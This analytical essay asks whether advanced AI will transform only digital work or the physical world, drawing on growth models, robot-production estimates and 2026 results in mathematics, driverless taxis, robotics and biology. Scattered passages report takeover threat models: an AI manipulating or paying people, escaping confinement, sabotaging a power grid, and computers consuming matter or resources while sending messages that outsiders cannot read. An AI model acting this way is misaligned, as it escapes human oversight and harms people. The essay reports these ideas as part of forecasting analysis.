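The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas apply similar reasoning to the claims of AI company leaders, some of whom talk of growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year or more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say they are extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline.

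They advise people to start with how much richer they expect to be in 15 years. A country that becomes twice as rich in that time grows by 4.7 per cent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich grows by 16.6 per cent. Even growth of 15 per cent a year would make a country about eight times as rich, and they suspect that most people who start this way will settle on a much lower rate.

Standard growth theory permits such an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour. Moll and Imas argue that in practice it would need five things at once:

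- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, and not on personal services or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy a large amount of value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 per cent. They are probably not independent, since an AI that could automate research could also automate other work more easily. The true figure could therefore be much higher. Moll and Imas have bet that real American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

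Imas illustrates the third and least obvious condition in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, or 200 units in all, so machines that could produce 10,000 units stand idle. The example assumes that the owners never want anything new and that nobody gives the workers an income. Real owners might want bigger houses, and governments might tax the owners to support the workers. But the example shows that physical life could stay the same, even if machines were able to change it, because nobody was paying for the change.

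The rate of economic growth is also a poor guide to whether change has reached the physical world. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over cognitive work. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth rises to 15 per cent a year. A country could therefore reach double-digit growth mainly through changes in office work.

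The moderate version is better tested by the pace of physical change. It would be wrong if physical projects began to go from first idea to everyday use many times faster, for example if new drugs routinely reached patients in one year instead of about a decade. It would also be wrong if AI kept improving for decades while construction, energy and medicine stayed where they were. The strong version would then be closer to the truth.

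### Demand for computing

In October 2026, Quiggin responded to a discussion of Moll and Imas's article by reposting his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which he thought had already sketched the relevant analysis. In the review, he observed that people whose lives revolved around computers had seen extraordinarily rapid progress, while change outside that narrow sector had become very slow. The average American, for example, spent more time in a car than a generation earlier and often travelled more slowly.

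Quiggin saw two possible results of ever cheaper computing. Computers might go on doing mostly what they do now, at almost no cost. Their contribution to growth would then fade towards zero, and the rest of the economy would continue as usual. Or digital methods might keep taking over activities that had not been digital, which would then improve as fast as computers. This had already happened in communications, where, according to Quiggin, technical progress ran at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then jumped to about 70 per cent around 1990.

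Quiggin expresses the choice as the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people respond when the price falls. Suppose people spend $100 on computing and the price then halves five times. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy about 181 times as much and spend $566, so computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If it is 0.5, they buy less than six times as much and spend $18, so the share shrinks until it is trivial. The share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why he calls this a knife-edge.

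In late November, Quiggin noted that the elasticity has stayed close to 1 for decades. In 2005, he had suggested that this might be because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. He now leans towards expecting AI to transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields unchanged, which would mean the elasticity falls below 1.

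However, the elasticity depends on what computing can do, so it isn't a fixed fact about consumers. If AI learned to run a building site, people would have a new reason to buy much more computing. Spending on computation is therefore an early sign of whether AI is finding uses outside its present fields, but not an explanation of why.

### Inside and outside a virtual society

The observer-relative version comes from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. He called them insiders, and called the biological people watching from the ordinary world outsiders. He asked what each group would notice as the computers running the simulation got faster.

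If the extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their surroundings equally, the insiders notice no change, because their thoughts and their clocks speed up together. If they could see the ordinary world, it would appear to slow almost to a stop.

The outsiders would see the opposite. At first they could record events in the virtual society and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their equipment would be too slow to record what was happening. The insiders might send them summaries at a rate a human brain could absorb, but Hutter thought that intelligent conversation between the two groups would soon end. Another reason he gave was that an efficient society would compress its messages, and, according to information theory, perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. Even if the society were making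 the greatest intellectual advance in history, the outsiders might detect only heat and apparent noise.

Hutter concluded that neither group might observe an intelligence explosion. To explain how that could be, he separated it from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing power. A chess program that finds the same moves in half the time is faster, but it isn't obviously more intelligent. What speed does for a mind depends on what else speeds up:

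- If only the mind gets faster, it can think longer about each thing it observes. Its decisions should improve, but it receives less new information for every hour of its own time.
- If only its surroundings get faster, it has more information for each decision and less time to think.
- If both get faster together, its decisions stay the same and simply come sooner.

The first case is Kelly's objection from the point of view of a much faster mind. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a three-year experiment on mice would seem to last 3,000 years, and the mind would have hardly anything new to think about while it waited.

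Extra computing power could also go into creating more minds, each as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter doubted that this continues without limit. He considered an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improved. He gave little argument for this claim, which Chan and colleagues directly contradict in their case for a software-driven explosion.

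Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't be beaten, however fast the opponent thinks. He had earlier helped define a general measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent achieves goals across all possible environments, and that measure has a maximum too. If people were already near that maximum, outsiders could replay the virtual society in slow motion and understand what they saw. He doubted that people are that close, but could not rule it out.

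Hutter's virtual society could still affect the physical world, because its insiders would need hardware, which robots in real factories would have to build from the insiders' designs. In what he called an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers, and people outside can watch safely. In an outward explosion, the computers take up more and more matter, and the outsiders have to compete with them for resources and would probably lose. Only the inward explosion fits the digital-only view, and Hutter thought computing in his own time was growing in both ways.

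Much of this argument analyzes an imagined case, so evidence can test only parts of it. It would be wrong about real AI if people outside the virtual society could keep following and checking what the fastest systems did. It would also give no reason to expect a purely digital change if that society kept sending out designs that people used, or kept taking land and electricity that people wanted.

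### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues give a precise version of the idea that the change would stay within a few fields. They divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which produce economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. The broad ones "dangle" from this loop, affected by it but not contributing to it.

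In this model, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while economic output does not. The outcome depends on the pass-through, the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency and broad capabilities accelerate together if the pass-through stays constant, but broad capabilities can lag behind if it falls as algorithms improve.

As in the simpler models, algorithms accelerate if the strength of the feedback is above 1. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum of that strength and a term called the superelasticity must exceed 1. The superelasticity is negative when the pass-through is falling. If the feedback has a strength of 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3, the sum is 0.9. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15 per cent, but the pass-through falls by about 19 per cent. The growth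 rate of broad capabilities therefore falls by about 7 per cent, so AI's usefulness outside AI research grows more and more slowly even as its algorithms improve faster and faster.

Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that computers could surpass people at optimising algorithms first, because they already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Computers may lack the data needed to learn other practical work. Reed (2026) makes an informal version of the argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputing the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates its own research.

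The boundary between narrow and broad capabilities depends largely on how easily somebody can check the result, rather than on whether the task is digital or physical. Running a company or settling a legal dispute happens mostly through words, but nobody can quickly tell whether it went well. A camera can confirm in a second that a part has been placed in a box. So a narrow acceleration might reach some physical tasks before it reached much office work.

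Cunningham and colleagues admit that such a clean division is a strong simplification. A real narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, and progress there could spill over into work that is harder to check. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast concerns well-specified tasks, so it fits both a narrow acceleration and the start of a broad one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to track how several generations of the same models perform on hard-to-check work. If progress on that work sped up as much as progress on code, the acceleration would not be narrow.

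## The view that digital intelligence would remake the physical world

Munkittrick asked how a superintelligence would act on anything outside a computer. People who expect AI to remake the physical world have four answers. It could direct people to do physical work. It could design drugs, materials and chips for existing industry to make. It could control machines that are already connected to networks, or it could build robots that build more robots. Each route has a different slowest step, so the same AI might change one part of the physical world within months and another only after decades.

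### Four routes out of the data centre

The quickest way for an AI to start acting on the physical world is to direct people. It could run a biology laboratory as a professor does, by telling other people which experiments to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that an AI could pay or manipulate large numbers of people. He points out that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met. The human work is the slowest step. An apprentice electrician with an AI watching through a phone camera might make fewer mistakes, but she would still have to pull every cable through the wall herself.

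The slowest step in bringing an AI-designed product into use depends on the product. Drug companies can often make a new pill with equipment they already have, but testing it on patients takes years. A new chip may need new factory equipment, and a new material may need a supply chain that doesn't exist yet. Chan and colleagues warn that harmful designs could spread faster than helpful ones. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

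Commands to a connected machine arrive in a fraction of a second, and Vinge's networks that "wake up" would have been able to send them from the start. But a machine can do only what its makers built it for, so controlling such machines is better suited to sabotage than to construction. A self-driving van can carry bricks to a building site but can't unload them. An AI with control of a power grid could switch it off in a minute but would need builders to add a power station.

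Robots could eventually build more robots without human labour. They could multiply only as fast as the whole industrial system, including its mines, chip factories and power stations, could copy itself.

One route can also lead to another. Munkittrick thought a hostile AI would need a factory that could run without people, but people could build the first robot factories under an AI's direction and work in them until robots took over. Davidson and MacAskill, in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), expect roughly this order, with AI-directed human labour first, then machines that replicate on their own, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms. Chalmers doubted that people could keep a superintelligence confined to a virtual world.

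### Loops that run through chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Only the software loop can run entirely inside existing data centres. Better chips still have to be made in factories. To expand chip production, AI and robots would have to build more factories, along with the power stations and mines that supply them. An explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip technology together, or on all three loops.

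The gains from the three loops multiply. If software becomes twice as efficient, each chip becomes twice as fast, and industry makes twice as many chips, AI companies have eight times the research capacity. If software stops improving, the other two loops still give them four times as much. An explosion that included chip production would start more slowly, but a shortage of chips would be less likely to stop it. It would also contradict the strong digital-only view while it was still under way, since doubling the number of chips requires building things.

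Davidson and colleagues show how research in one field can make up for a weak feedback loop in another. As a simplified example, suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes software 1.6 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as fast. If only software improved, each doubling of effort would multiply research capacity by only 1.6, so the next doubling would take longer. The same would happen if only chips improved. When both improve, each doubling multiplies capacity by 1.6 × 1.4, or 2.24, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates.

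A richer economy can also pay for more research, which provides another link. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic links together outweigh diminishing returns. This is how the simulation by Davidson and colleagues could reach a singularity within six years with so little automation outside software research.

The main weakness of the hardware loop is its delay. If each generation of chips takes three years to design and put into use, the loop completes only two cycles in six years. Past chip research did bring far better returns than in the example, though part of the gain came from bigger factories and budgets.

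Factories also make it very hard for generation times to shrink towards zero, which Ord showed must happen in a finite-time singularity. The six-year result is therefore much better evidence that the loops could reinforce one another than it is evidence that physical industry would change by a particular date.

### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is a large acceleration in physical production, caused by machines that build more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated how quickly American industry could copy itself if robots did all the work. He assumed that AI could do the work people do at a competitive cost, but he assumed no new technology and no superintelligence.

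Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He applied von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow, and found that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He measured physical output because prices would change too much for GDP to be a useful guide.

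A toy economy shows why this is so much faster than present growth. Suppose there are ten identical plants, each of which can make the equipment for one new plant a year, and one of the ten wears out every year. If the owners reinvest everything, they have 19 plants after a year. If people consume four fifths of the output, roughly as they do now, the owners have only 11. At present the owners have little reason to build the other eight, because nobody would be available to work in them. That would change if the plants could make their own workers. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

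Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that a second robot factory can be an exact copy of the first, whereas each round of a software feedback loop requires a new improvement, and improvements may get harder to find.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. Binder argues that the mechanical parts have been good enough for decades and that robots lacked a mind to control them. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. But those people had a lifetime of practice at handling objects, and an AI would need equivalent practice.

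Binder expects robots to be cheap because a humanoid uses similar parts to a car. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of work around the clock. At 40 hours a week, that would take 25 weeks, and if the robot also worked at a quarter of a person's speed, it would take almost two years. These figures leave out electricity and repairs. However, the growth estimate does not depend on very cheap robots, because robots and chips make up such a small part of total output that making them ten times as expensive would barely slow growth.

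Output could not immediately start doubling every year, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, whereas actual US generation barely grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s. Robot production in the model rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. For comparison, the United States builds about ten million motor vehicles a year.

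Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people during the boom. It would also take time for everyone to become rich, because giving the whole world the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.

Raw materials would probably not stop the growth early on. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If people also chose not to burn coal and gas, Binder expects output to double about every two years rather than every year, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants cost more at today's prices.

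Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. At that rate, output would grow about 8,000-fold in three months, so shortages of energy and materials would matter almost immediately. Binder's annual doubling requires only known production methods, but weekly doubling would require machines that copy themselves far faster than any factory can today.

In Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder defended roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. This criticism is fair, because the tables measure how fast an automated economy could grow, and Binder himself says that present AI systems are not close to being able to run one.

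### Amodei's middle position

Amodei expects very large physical changes but thinks intelligence alone cannot produce them quickly in every field. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI has no body, but it can direct people and control laboratory equipment. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could do in its first five to ten years.

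Amodei rejected both the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production, and he proposed asking the same about extra intelligence. Extra intelligence adds little where something else is in short supply, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

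Like Kelly, Amodei thinks slow experiments and missing data would hold back even a country of geniuses. Chaotic systems would also hold it back, because tiny errors in measuring them grow rapidly. If the errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Laws, habits and the limits of physics also restrict what a very intelligent AI could do.

Amodei still thought biology could move about ten times as fast. He estimated that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. He concluded that a lack of insight had delayed such discoveries more than a lack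 of experiments had. If most of them do not depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

That would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He was very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt. The CRISPR example only partly supports his argument. Biologists spent some of those 25 years collecting the genome sequences that revealed what the system did, so a cleverer scientist in 1990 might still have lacked the data.

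His cancer forecast also assumes more than a faster version of the current trend. He noted that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and thought reductions of 95 per cent or more were possible. At 2 per cent a year, the rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years, 87 per cent in 100, and 95 per cent in almost 150. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster research cannot repeat.

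Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. Detecting an effect half as large generally takes about four times as many patients. Amodei argued that much better drugs would therefore get through trials faster, and pointed out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But the pandemic also sped up those vaccine trials, because many participants caught the disease within weeks. Participants in a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would not develop it that quickly.

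Amodei has since paid more attention to regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and warned that AI would "jam or overload" the system without reform. He wanted agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some tests. These predictions might replace some animal toxicity tests, for example, or reduce the number of doses a trial has to compare.

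His forecasts have also become less conditional, at least as the press has reported them. In 2024 he counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026, after Anthropic's Claude discovered a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). In November he told investors, in a video for Anthropic's stock market listing, that four diseases could stop being major unsolved challenges for medicine in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) identifies them as cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness.

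*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and several doctors called the timeline for cancer impossible. By Amodei's own figures, if approval still takes seven to eight years, a treatment would have to enter the regulatory process by about 2029 to reach patients by late 2036, which leaves only two or three years for the discovery. His November forecast therefore depends on faster approval as well as better science, and he made it while his company was trying to sell shares.

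### When slow steps get replaced

Jones and Tonetti are right that a process can go no faster than its slowest necessary step allows. But people can sometimes make that step unnecessary, and they have more reason to try as everything else speeds up. Suppose one step takes 10 weeks of a 100-week project. Halving it shortens the project by 5 per cent. If AI has already cut the other 90 weeks to 10, halving it shortens the project by 25 per cent. In Amodei's view, intelligence would gradually find ways around many of the obstacles that limited it at first.

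Medical trials show when this can work. Suppose researchers have to follow patients for six years to learn whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease. If they test ten drugs one after another, with each trial's design depending on the last result, the work takes 60 years. Now suppose that during the first trial they find a blood test that shows after six months whether a drug will work. The first trial still takes six years, but the other nine take four and a half years in total, so the whole programme takes ten and a half years.

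This saves time only if the blood test reliably predicts the disease. To find that out, researchers would have to wait and see who became ill, though stored blood from older trials might spare them the wait. A drug that works in a new way could make the test misleading, and then they would need another long trial. Slow steps are easiest to replace when many later projects share them and a quicker measurement can stand in for the result, and hardest when people want to know what happens over a long time, such as whether an implant will last thirty years.

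If the weak link is a task that only people can do, workers can move to it from the tasks that machines have taken over. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to learn most of the remaining tasks in that time. This works for tasks that most people could learn quickly, but training warehouse workers to do brain surgery, for example, would take many years.

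Intelligence helps least when the slow step is getting permission. Binder thinks competition would overcome this obstacle too, because any state or country that banned the robots would see its neighbours get rich. But Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fears held back, and rivalry between countries did not remove those barriers. Governments might have a stronger motive to allow the robots, because in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

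## What AI has and has not changed in the physical world

By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for more than a century. Their record on roads and in factories and laboratories is much more mixed. This difference is relevant to all three versions of the digital-only view: that AI will never change physical life, that it will change physical life only as fast as construction, trials and law allow, and that people outside the fastest systems may be unable to tell what is happening inside them.

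### Mathematics

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the six months before the proof. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time one had settled even a somewhat famous problem. In September, the company solved a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of the famous Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) called the solution "an incredible accomplishment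 to say the least". In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

Few people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Benchmark scores rose just as quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

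Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, not as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it down, and not an easier statement under the same name. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had then accepted the proof.

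Fast checking probably helps explain why AI has advanced so far in mathematics. An AI can find out almost at once which of a thousand attempted proofs work, while a company would need years to find out which of a thousand possible drugs do. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. If so, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, even though most of the planning happens in emails and spreadsheets.

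The year's results also began to put people in the position of the outside observers of Hutter's virtual society, who cannot keep up with it. Mathematicians know that Alpöge's proof is right but expect to spend months working out what ideas it contains. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis in 1999, said the first version of the refutation OpenAI sent him was completely unreadable. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo and other outside experts produced a clearer version before the company published anything, and that a working group plans to write a proof that people can read in full.

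This weakly supports the observer-relative version. Hutter thought outsiders might eventually detect only heat and apparent noise, whereas these outsiders could check a 17-million-line proof within a day. They can still tell whether the results are true, even though they have fallen behind in understanding them.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a good example of a great digital result with no physical effect. It concerns a puzzle made of switches and rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number, so a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this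 kind of exponential growth in the work. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be written as such puzzles, so a fast method could matter a great deal outside mathematics.

OpenAI's method avoids the exponential growth only for puzzles too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm will therefore not improve factory schedules, though somebody may find a version that helps with smaller puzzles.

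The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not changed physical life either. This is little evidence about AI, because a theorem rarely changes physical life within weeks, whoever proves it. Mathematicians had also assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and had written hundreds of papers on its consequences. In 2014 Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The actual proof required only a mathematician, an AI and existing data centres.

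### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI changing ordinary physical life. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

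Taken literally, the strong version of the view that the change stays digital is false. deBoer wrote that the digital revolution "never breached that membrane between the virtual and the physical", and that language models showed no sign of doing so. Waymo's cars grew out of a different branch of AI from language models, but software drives them, and they carry people across cities.

deBoer has a reply available. He regards the smartphone as a refinement of older inventions, since people already had telephones, cameras and satellite navigation. In the same way, somebody in a driverless taxi is still sitting in a car, on the same roads, and arrives no sooner than before. Driverless cars do not yet compare with the arrival of the car itself, so they leave Gordon's thesis about the century after 1870 intact.

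But the safety gains could become a large change by deBoer's own standards. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If driverless cars replaced all human drivers in the country and reduced deaths by the same proportion as Waymo's have reduced injury crashes, they would save more than 30,000 lives a year. About 20,000 American babies die before their first birthday each year, so this would save more lives than ending infant mortality in the US.

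Waymo's data cannot yet show that deaths would fall that far. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three in the 270 million miles Waymo has driven. A difference of one or two could easily be luck. Waymo also chose where its cars drive. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so they cover 270 million in about 45 minutes.

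In November the expansion met the kind of obstacle expected under the moderate version. Several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. A week later its cars were still operating on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

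Cunningham and colleagues, writing about AI research, call a job automatable when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost, and automated only when AI actually does it. Regulation or slow adoption can delay automation for years after a job becomes automatable. Freeway driving is somewhere between the two. The cars had been carrying passengers on freeways, so the task is clearly possible, but they made mistakes in rare situations that most human drivers would handle easily. Both the software and the ban can change. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, so getting this far has taken seventeen years, which is about the pace one would expect under the moderate version.

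### Robots

Most physical work requires touching things, which a taxi has to avoid. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning what a robot sees and the instructions it receives into movements. DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. A separate model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

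The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the trial was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the time per attempt or the speed of the line. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare the robot with a human worker. If a line needed one container a minute and the robot got 4 per cent of them wrong, somebody would have to correct about 19 mistakes per eight-hour shift. That might still be worthwhile if one person could look after several robots, but it would be expensive if each mistake stopped the line.

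DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier model's, and it worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the individual results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
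|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

A model's failure at a task does not show that the task is beyond software. The earlier model failed every time it tried to close the toolbox, and a newer model now nearly always succeeds. But a robot that sweeps up the rubbish only half of the time is not much use as a cleaner. In July, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described robots running the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, as still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

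General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A closely related model scores near the maximum on one of the hardest tests in mathematics, so the result fits the claim that physical skill is lagging. But it is also evidence against the gap being permanent, because a model built for text could control a body at all. In a simulation, though, motors don't wear out and surfaces are never unexpectedly slippery, so the same models might do worse with a real robot.

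Weak visual perception may be one cause of the gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Google researchers, contains 544 questions that people find easy, each based on a question that some AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

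Small errors matter more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a physical job depends on a long series of judgements. If a robot has to judge 20 things by eye and gets each right 97 per cent of the time, it gets all 20 right only 54 per cent of the time. A robot can often look again and correct itself, so this estimate is too pessimistic. The exam is also weak evidence about robots, because it did not test physical skills such as holding a cup, and its questions came from known failures rather than a fair sample of everyday scenes. But the finding about reasoning time is important if it holds for robots as well, because it would mean that more reasoning cannot make up for poor vision.

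Even excellent robots change little until factories make a lot of them. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, almost the same as the year before. Most of them are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Humanoids are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025. If that number doubled every year, makers would ship about 13 million in 2035. Today's small numbers show that an industrial explosion had not begun by 2025. They do not refute Binder's projection, which reaches tens of millions within a few years but starts only once AI can do nearly all human work.

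### Laboratories and medicine

AI was expected to affect the physical world soonest by telling people what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this directly by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both worked on a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, and the researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

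Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at the task of growing cells in culture, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the group without it, but a difference of that size could have been due to chance.

The trial supports the view that handling equipment is a bottleneck that good advice cannot remove. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the core set was so hard that hardly anybody finished it. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished with it and five without it, and that difference would probably not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size. The trial also took place in the summer of 2025 with models that are old by December 2026, so the result cannot show what a novice could do with a current one.

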